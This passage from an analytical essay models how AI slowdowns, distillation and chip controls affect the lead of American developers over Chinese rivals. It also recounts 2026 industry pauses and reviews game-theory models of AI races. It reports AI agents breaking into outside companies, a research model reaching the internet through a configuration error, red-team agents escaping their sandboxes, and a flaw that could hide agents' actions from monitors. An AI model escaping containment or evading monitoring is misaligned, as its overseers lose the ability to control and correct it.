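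The table uses the formula above to calculate the effect of each policy over six months. It assumes that the follower starts 6.5 months behind, that its own research continues at the leader's full speed, and that both sides at first release models as soon as they finish them. Drafting closes a fifth of the distance to the leader under weak dependence and half under strong dependence. Each policy applies to all the leading American developers. The figures are for the day the policy ends, when both sides return to their old speeds, and before the follower has learned from anything the leader releases afterward.

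| Policy for six months | Dependence on the leader | Lead (months) | Public gap (months) | Difference between released models (months of progress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak or strong | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Leader at half speed | Weak | 4.1 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Leader at half speed | Strong | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| No new releases | Weak | 7.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| No new releases | Strong | 9.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
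| Both | Weak | 4.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Both | Strong | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The public gap compares dates, so it can grow while the lead shrinks. Suppose the leader runs at half speed and the follower depends strongly on it. In six months the follower makes 4.5 months of progress and reaches a level the leader's products had reached two months before the policy began. That was eight months earlier, so the public gap has grown from 6.5 months to 8, although the lead has shrunk to 5. If the leader paused and the follower didn't depend on it at all, the public gap would stay at 6.5 months until the follower drew level, so a leader that watched only that gap would get no warning.

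**Limits on computing power or automated research.** Under the 3.25-month rule, a company that lost half its computing power would end up 3.25 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the whole effect arrived within six months, the company would make 2.75 months of progress in that time, about half its usual speed. It would then return to its old speed if its remaining computing power grew as fast as before. ChinaTalk likewise argues that American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less ground than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. Under the rule, they would have to give up fifteen-sixteenths of their computing power to lose their whole advantage in chips.

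A fixed cap on American computing power is more dangerous than a one-time cut, because the United States would lose another 3.25 months of its lead each time China's computing power doubled.

Limits on automated research directly slow the leader's progress, but their effect on its lead depends on whether rivals automate. If AI would have doubled the speed of American research and left China's unchanged, a ban would only prevent the American lead from growing. If Chinese companies automated their research while American companies could not, the lead would shrink, and the Chinese companies might even use American models to automate.

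**Release delays.** ChinaTalk gives a rough example in which drafting is worth six months to China and American companies hold their models back for six months longer. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may not change much. But going six months without new models is not the same as losing the six months of total benefit that China has built up from drafting. In the table, a strongly dependent follower loses only three months of progress during a six-month delay.

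The lead still grows, because the leader keeps developing at full speed. But customers would see the follower come within 3.5 months of progress of the leader's best product, or within 1.7 months if the follower depended weakly on the leader. Politicians could easily take this as evidence that China was catching up and demand an end to the delay.

The size of the lead afterwards depends on how the delay ends. If the leader releases six months of held-back work at once, the follower can learn from it and the lead eventually returns to 6.5 months. If the leader also holds every later model for six months, the lead stays at 9.5 months under strong dependence. Either way, testers get more time with each model, and the leader loses some sales. ChinaTalk expects that the lost revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies, though American companies would still have less to spend on chips.

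**Both together.** Under strong dependence, the combined policy leaves the lead at 6.5 months, because the follower loses as much speed as the leader. Under weak dependence, the lead falls to 4.7 months. Once the leader released its backlog and the follower had learned from it, the lead would fall to 5 months under strong dependence and 4.1 under weak, the same as under half speed alone. The whole reduction in the lead therefore comes after the leader publishes again if dependence is strong, while most of it comes before then if dependence is weak.

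### Followers that do their own research

The table treats Chinese developers as one follower, although they don't all rely on American models to the same extent. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing him as saying that distilling Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass the leader.

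A leader's margin is its lead over the strongest follower. If ByteDance were 6.5 months behind American developers and needed nothing from them, a six-month pause would cut the American lead to two weeks, even if Moonshot relied heavily on Claude. ByteDance can still learn from American papers and products, so this is an extreme case. But a leader should plan around the least dependent of its strong rivals, because the average dependence of Chinese companies will make a slowdown look safer than it is.

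Chinese companies have made important innovations, particularly in efficiency. AI Under Heaven argues that most of these still help them build versions of American products, which follow the originals by four to six months. Shortages of chips and good data encourage copying, because it is faster than building the infrastructure they would need to work independently. A long American slowdown would change that incentive, since companies with nothing new to copy would have to put more into their own research. Their dependence on American products would probably decline as the slowdown went on. Two years would be long enough for much of this to happen, though six months may not be.

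### What hidden reasoning does to the gap

Anthropic's early figures suggest that hiding Claude's reasoning and the company's other protections have cut distillers' data by 90 per cent or more. If so, followers may already depend less on distillation than IFP's estimate implies. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic now also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation, and that its measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning.

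Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the protections, and ChinaTalk describes some. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly when they were trained on these reconstructions. In programming, a follower has less need for the reasoning because it can copy the actions a model takes and run tests to see whether the code works. A follower that loses 90 per cent of the data may also keep much more than 10 per cent of the benefit if the remaining data is well chosen.

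Even a complete block would widen the gap slowly. A strongly dependent follower would keep what it had already learned and continue at half speed, falling behind by another half month each month. If it started 6.5 months behind, it would take five months to reach the nine-month gap that Tom's Hardware projects and more than a year to reach a 13-month gap. Measurements from late 2026 therefore provide little evidence about protections that Anthropic described only that October.

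Blocking distillation lengthens the lead, but the follower then relies on its own research, which does not slow down when the leader does. If the lead had grown to 13 months, a six-month pause would shorten it to seven. That is still twice the 3.5 months that would have remained if the follower had kept distilling the leader's models. Blocking distillation is worthwhile for a leader that wants to slow down, but it has to come well before the slowdown to be of much use.

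### Rented and smuggled chips

The 16-fold advantage could grow or shrink a lot. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent them in data centres abroad. If China lost that two-thirds and could not replace it, a 16-fold advantage would become 48-fold, and the lead from computing power would be about 18 months under the rule, instead of 13. If China doubled its computing power relative to America's, the lead would fall to just under 10 months. Drafting that closed half the distance would reduce these leads to about nine and five months.

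Enforcement can make a difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on renting too, and data centres in the region now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced further restrictions on chips.

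A limit on American computing power would put more pressure on these export rules. Most of the chips that China can't buy now go to American customers. If a limit stopped American developers from using more, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China, and owners of idle data centres would have a stronger reason to rent to Chinese companies. A government that imposed the limit without also enforcing its export rules could shorten its lead by slowing American developers while Chinese developers gained computing power.

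### Rivals in the same country

None of this protects an American leader from another American company. The top American developers are much closer in computing power, and none of them has a far stronger rival to learn from. They hire one another's researchers, so methods spread quickly, but a rival two months behind has few left to copy. If that rival stayed at full speed, it would pass a paused leader in about two months.

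If only one American company withheld its models, Chinese developers would not lose much either, because they could distil the best model that another American company was selling. Z.ai did this when Fable's safeguards frustrated it. ChinaTalk's conclusion therefore applies to a government that can restrain every leading American developer at once. A single company that slowed down would fall behind its American rivals first, and Chinese companies would continue to benefit from the work of whichever rival took the lead.

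## How rivals responded to the slowdowns of 2026

The US government could have made a slowdown safer for a leading American AI company by restraining the company's domestic rivals too, but in 2026 it did not. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work anyway, one at a time and largely in public. Other companies' actions in the following weeks are the first real evidence of how rivals react to a slowdown.

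### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that this second pause covered OpenAI's most capable models and ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it lasted 11 days, so it began on about 20 September.

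During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it restarted. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

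Anthropic's main slowdown was a delay in pre-training its next model. Amodei announced it on 30 November together with two smaller measures.

| Measure | Dates | Stated reason | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | A research model got onto the internet | OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The model did not go on sale |
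| Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the model's weights, and better alignment | A filing for investors in October and Amodei's essay, but neither start date |
| Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Misuse | Missing releases |
| Anthropic keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable models | 14 days after training | Time for people to study the model | Only Anthropic's description |

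KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the dates for GPT-6.1 Astra. Only the model's release was delayed, so OpenAI could have continued developing it after the training pause ended.

After its September pause, OpenAI waited 22 days to disclose that it had resumed training, twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that relied on public statements could have thought for most of October that OpenAI was still paused, and could have slowed down in response to a pause that was already over.

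### How much Anthropic's delay cost it

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He explained that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

Losing six full weeks of progress would be much riskier for a leader with American rivals than for one with Chinese rivals. In the earlier example of two American companies with no public gap, it would raise the apparent leader's chance of being behind from 25 to 42 per cent. Against the Chinese follower in the nine-month example, that chance would still be less than 1 per cent.

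But Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, and that Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay. UA.News calls pre-training the most expensive stage of building a model, but the SemiAnalysis projections mentioned earlier put it at only 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing by late 2026, and post-training could have continued throughout.

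The transfer of staff may matter more. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following. A reorganisation on that scale takes longer to undo than a pause in training, since a company can restart a training run in a day.

Outsiders cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The timing fits, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

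The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October for its public share sale. In it, the company said that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors'. Any rival that read the prospectus knew about the delay five weeks before the essay appeared.

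Anthropic had made a longer but different sacrifice earlier in the year. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. Since Anthropic could keep using Mythos internally, the lead it gave up was mostly in the market.

### Support in September

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as his second reason for slowing down, after the acceleration of AI research. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought it a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure and wanted every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. He said he was not asking anyone to halt training.

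His competitors quickly supported him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis as supporters. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The one firm commitment Alberto mentions is Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had done. This would make a slowdown easier to verify without itself slowing development.

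OpenAI paused training about eight days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay calling for slower progress. The escape of OpenAI's research model explains the pause better than the essay does, and OpenAI resumed training once it had made its repairs. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay and about two days into OpenAI's pause. Training, testing and launching a frontier model takes longer than two days, so Anthropic must have been preparing the release before the pause began.

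By October the companies were discussing details. Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had considered, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Altman replied indirectly by suggesting he could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The White House was more open to sharing information than to slowing down. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed its incident hotline with China and noted that its Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

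China's *Global Times* responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, and its reaction may not match what Chinese officials think in private. But the Indian Express notes that in the same essay Amodei backed restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. A Chinese reader could easily conclude from this that he wanted China to stay behind.

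### The statements of 30 November

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. By November it was acting alone, but Amodei did not expect others to follow without a law. His second essay set out principles for such a law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and a general duty to pace development. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

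The speed limit would be a waiting period. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, a new model that advances the frontier can help with safety work immediately but must wait 14 days before helping to build a more capable successor. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. By comparison, Anthropic had just imposed a delay of about 42 days on itself.

Altman and Brockman published their post a few hours later, arguing that developers should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people and should have to show their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a technical measure of its models' progress, although the figures are commercially sensitive. The company also said it would rather never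 build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

These are proposals for the future. For the present, OpenAI wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI". It cited its September pause as proof that it had already accepted a "real competitive cost". The pause lasted eleven days, about an eighth of a three-month lead, so the claim is fair, but the setback was modest and an accident had left OpenAI little choice. Anthropic's delay is almost four times as long, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. Of the year's slowdowns, rivals could most reasonably take Anthropic's as a sign of intent.

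### What other companies released

At Davos in January, Amodei was very confident that he and Hassabis could work out a slowdown if China were out of the race. Hassabis endorsed the September essay, yet Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of programming agents. In September, Google manager Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants to limit.

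Google and Meta also had accidents like the ones that stopped OpenAI. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. Google reported on 18 September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. A company that can keep a break-in quiet for four months could probably keep a short pause quiet too, so Google may have slowed some internal work without telling anyone.

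Chinese companies also kept releasing models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other factors affected their pace, such as Z.ai's reported shortage of chips and the new obstacles to distillation. Nobody could separate the effects of these factors from the effect of an 11-day pause in San Francisco.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested a more hopeful link between the slowdowns. He thought Anthropic had become less worried about Chinese competitors because they were struggling to distil American models, and noted that OpenAI had already been forced to slow down by a similar amount. If he is right, OpenAI's slowdown led to Anthropic's by making it safer for Anthropic to be careful. The timing is consistent with this, since Anthropic's prospectus appeared five weeks after OpenAI's pause began. But this is one reader's guess, and Amodei attributes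 the delay to a higher standard of safety.

### Whether a joint slowdown protects incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked the November essay within hours. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that only large developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would end up writing the rules and keeping new competitors out. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

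Part of the charge follows from arithmetic. If every developer moves at half speed, a newcomer needs twice as long to catch up, and the leader keeps selling the better product in the meantime. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this to reassure the leading companies, but their competitors worry that the leaders will keep that advantage. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up.

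The waiting period could shrink the leader's lead. If Congress copied Anthropic's rule, the wait would apply only to models that advance the frontier. The leader would have to wait two or three months before using each new model to build the next, while a follower whose models did not advance the frontier could use them immediately. A law that put the same paperwork on every developer would instead favour the largest.

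Critics also suspect Anthropic's motives, because the September essay came while the company was preparing to sell shares and the November one came 11 days after they began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, possibly because investors saw the slowdown as good for business. Tech Trenches cautions that investors had been able to read about the delay in October, and that index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was being added to a major index. A company can also profit from a rule that is needed, so the financial motive is a reason to have someone else draft the law but is weak evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

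### What would show that a rival seized an opening

Several heads of AI companies praised pacing in September, but their companies kept launching models that autumn. These launches are weak evidence that the companies were exploiting a pause, because companies with no intention of doing so would have launched most of the same models anyway.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a rival is equally likely to exploit a pause or stick to its plans. Suppose also that a rival exploiting the pause has a 95 per cent chance of launching something within two months, and one sticking to its plans has a 90 per cent chance. Seeing a launch in that time should then raise the observer's estimate that the rival is exploiting the pause from 50 per cent to only about 51.

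A rival's real response would also take longer to appear. OpenAI held o3 for at least 117 days before releasing it. If a rival had finished a model on the day OpenAI's September pause began and held it for 117 days, the public would not have seen it until mid-January 2027. The rival could release it sooner by cutting testing short, but a model it began training because of the pause would arrive later still.

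Test scores would not reveal a short sprint by a rival. Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a rival that doubled its rate of progress for eight weeks would gain roughly two extra points. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be three points in either direction.

Records from inside the companies would be far more informative, because they could show whether a rival moved a training run forward after learning of a pause, shifted chips or staff from safety to capabilities, or shortened the testing of a model that was nearly ready. If a rival that exploited the pause had a 30 per cent chance of moving a run forward, and one that did not had a 5 per cent chance, finding that a rival had done so would raise the observer's estimate of the probability that it exploited the pause from 50 per cent to 86 per cent. The records would need dates, because a decision made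 before the pause could not have been a response to it.

The same records could show restraint, most convincingly if a company that had suffered no accident of its own and had enough chips postponed a run soon after a competitor did. Anthropic's delay will soon provide another chance to look for restraint. The company is due to begin pre-training in January, and WPXI reports that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Google and OpenAI have known of the delay since 30 November at the latest, so an evaluator with access to their training schedules could compare their October plans with what they do this winter.

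## Whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer

An evaluator who compared several developers' training schedules would also learn how far apart the developers were. Telling them could make the race safer or more dangerous. In the example of the nine-month lead, better information about the follower let the leader safely pause for longer. But a developer that learns a rival is right behind it may cut back on safety to stay in front.

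In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded that the danger grows as competing teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. They call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the safest case in their model is one in which no team knows even its own capabilities.

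### A race with one winner

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, whatever precautions the losers took.

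A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. This can nearly always change the result if μ is 0.1, but often can't if μ is 4, because the strongest possible team is then 4 ahead of the weakest.

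Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three cases:

- no information, in which no team knows any capability, including its own;
- private information, in which each team knows only its own; and
- public information, in which every team knows them all.

### How safe a leader can afford to be

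The equilibrium for two teams with public information takes only a little algebra. Let Δ be the leader's capability minus the follower's.

1. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. The follower can still win if it chooses a level just below *s* − Δ, which makes up for its lower capability.
2. If the follower does this, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*.
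3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which is the same as saying that *e* × *s* is greater than Δ.
4. The leader can go up to *s* = Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake, and has no reason to be less safe than that. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, it takes full precautions.

Suppose a developer would gain three months by dropping every precaution. A one-month lead is then a Δ of one third. If enmity is 1, a leader that knows its lead is one month takes a third of full precautions and has a 67 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A leader that knows it is three months ahead takes full precautions.

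With no information, every team chooses a precaution level of μ/(*ne*), or full precautions if that is more than 1. With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), up to the same maximum. The weakest teams take the biggest risks because they would rarely have won anyway, so they have little to lose by taking fewer precautions.

For two teams, averaging over all the capabilities they might have gives the following risks:

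| Information | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ/(2*e*) | 1 − μ/(2*e*) if μ < 2*e*, otherwise 0 |
| Private | *x*/(1 + *e*) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)) if μ < 1 + *e*, otherwise (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) |
| Public | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(3*e*) if μ < *e*, otherwise *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) |

### When secrecy is safer and when it is not

The next table applies the formulas to two sets of values, and adds the results for five teams.

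| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

When *e* is 1 and μ is 4, secrecy makes a two-team race safer. A winner that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is below 2. The stronger team wins, so the winner is below 2 only when both teams are, which happens in a quarter of races. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever the capability gap is less than 1, which happens in 44 per cent of races.

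When *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1, secrecy makes the race more dangerous. Even the strongest possible team takes only two-thirds of full precautions, because it can't rule out a rival of nearly equal strength. With public information, the leader takes no risk when it is ahead by at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races.

One example shows both effects. Suppose that enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.9. If the leader can't see its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3, it takes full precautions and the risk disappears. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.8, it cuts its safety level to 0.2 and the risk doubles to 80 per cent. Learning the rival's capability makes this leader safer only if the rival is less than two-thirds as capable. With an enmity of 1,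 the rival would have to be less than half as capable.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. When *e* is 0.5 and μ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private information from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

In both examples the safest case is no information, but a developer could not choose it today, because a company that has trained a frontier model can test it. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Of the three cases, private information is the closest to a race with hidden models, although rivals' released models make the real situation a little more open. The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and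 either can be safer.

### When a small lead may not win

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. Their two competitors are states, and a state whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

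The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6, and 88 per cent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race turns into Armstrong's. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one.

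Two states that know they are exactly level show best why this matters. If one of them lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to it, so it gains *esm*ε/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = 2/(*em*).

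With an enmity of 0.9, evenly matched rivals take full precautions when *m* is at most about 2.2. Their safety level falls to 0.37 when *m* is 6 and to 0.11 when it is 20. In Armstrong's race, they would take no precautions.

If luck plays a large part, learning that a rival is close does little harm, since cutting corners would barely improve a state's chances. Learning that a rival is far behind still helps. As *m* falls, states that know each other's capabilities quickly become safer, while those that know only their own do so more slowly, because the weak ones keep taking risks in case they are behind.

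In the paper's main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is more dangerous when *m* is below 6, and public information when it is above 6. That threshold applies only to those values of enmity and μ, which are rather unusual because they make the risk in Armstrong's formulas almost the same, about 49.5 per cent, under private and public information.

A decisive race is not enough to make disclosure harmful. When *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1, public information is safer by 14 percentage points even in Armstrong's perfectly decisive race. With that enmity, it becomes the more dangerous of the two only when μ is above 1.67. (The inequality printed in the paper would put the crossover at 2.42, apparently because it has a cube where Armstrong's formulas give a square.)

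In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager observe that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results while investing heavily in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. They conclude that openness seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

It is hard to say how decisive the race in AI is. First place has changed hands several times, which suggests that luck and new ideas still matter. But much recent progress has come from putting more computing power into known methods, which is closer to refining an existing technology. Automated AI research could also make a small lead more decisive. The paper's view of AI may be out of date, since it cited experts who thought human-level systems were decades away, much later than Amodei and Hassabis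 expected at Davos.

### If the loser can also cause a disaster

Both models at first assume that only the winner's AI is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues then let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, since a follower might run dangerous tests of its own. They find that this makes the race riskier regardless of how much rivals know about each other's capabilities, because each side bears less of the harm from its own carelessness, much as a country bears only part of the harm from its carbon emissions.

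The effect can be large. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 0.9, and the two states' precautions count equally, each chooses a safety level 55 per cent as high as before, provided the earlier level was below the maximum. Counting both states' precautions may be more realistic for AI, because a developer in second place can also lose control of a model.

One side may also fear a disaster more than the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies fear disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a state that fears disaster more takes more precautions, but it takes fewer when its rival is reckless than when its rival is equally careful.

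### The historical cases

The paper illustrates its argument with four races that fit different combinations of secrecy and distance between rivals. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly showed the United States that a close rival had overtaken it. President Eisenhower had given speed low priority in the American satellite programme, but he now hurried it. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January.

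Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where everyone could see a wide gap between rivals. States such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and the paper argues that this secrecy prevented rivals from responding with programmes of their own. It also argues that the United States took risks in its missile build-up of the late 1950s because it wrongly thought the secretive Soviet Union was far ahead.

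The missile case fits the theory badly. By the paper's own figures, the United States had 40 long-range missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up therefore came after the United States learned it was ahead, although earlier fears may have prompted some of the orders. The build-up was also a contest over quantity, which the paper distinguishes from a race for a new technology. The members of the treaty had other reasons for restraint, such as the threat of retaliation and the civilian nuclear technology they received in return.

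The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long a bomb would take, and they put far more money into the project. They later went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, had worried that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was improbable. But the United States had entered the war by 1942, which would have made the project more urgent anyway.

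### What changes when rivals can respond

In both models, the competitors choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and then one of them wins. Neither can check whether the other is taking precautions, or respond if it stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Armstrong's race is static, so it can't cover what happens when firms observe each other and coordinate over time. In their later model, where firms can respond to each other, revealing internal progress before release makes pacing easier to sustain.

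A small extension of Armstrong's model shows why the answer changes. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know that they are equally capable. Neither takes any precautions, so disaster is certain and both get 0. If both took full precautions, each would win half the time and get 0.5 on average. But a team that took slightly fewer precautions would be sure to win and get almost 1, so neither can count on the other's restraint.

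If the teams race repeatedly and see each other's precautions after every round, each can take full precautions until the other cuts corners, and then give up on safety for good. A team that cuts corners first then gets a payoff of almost 1 in that round and nothing afterwards, while a team that keeps taking precautions gets 0.5 in every round. Taking precautions is the better choice if the chance of another round is always above one half.

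The teams also knew each other's capabilities in the single round, but that didn't help them. Repeated rounds let them see each other's precautions and respond. A developer who learns a rival's capability only once is therefore in roughly the same position as Armstrong's teams, whereas monthly updates would also show whether the rival had slowed down.

Whether developers expect another round matters just as much. If they believe the next AI system will settle the race for good, they can't expect to punish cheating in a later round, and the models in which each developer chooses only once become the better guide. The belief that a lost lead can never be regained supports precautionary racing, and it would also make it more dangerous for close rivals to learn that they are close.

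### Disclosure between close rivals

Average risks can hide what disclosure does to rivals that are nearly level. When *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1, public information is safer on average, but not for them:

| Gap in capability | Share of races | Risk under private information | Risk under public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 44% | 63% | 76% |
| 0.25 or more | 56% | 50% | 15% |

A government that had to choose a disclosure rule without knowing the gap between rivals should go by the average and, in this example, choose openness. If it already had good reason to think the rivals were level, disclosing their capabilities alone would probably make the race more dangerous.

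The government could not avoid this problem by having an evaluator reveal only wide gaps, because the developers would infer from silence that the gap was narrow. To prevent that, the evaluator would have to stay silent about some wide gaps too, and lose part of the benefit.

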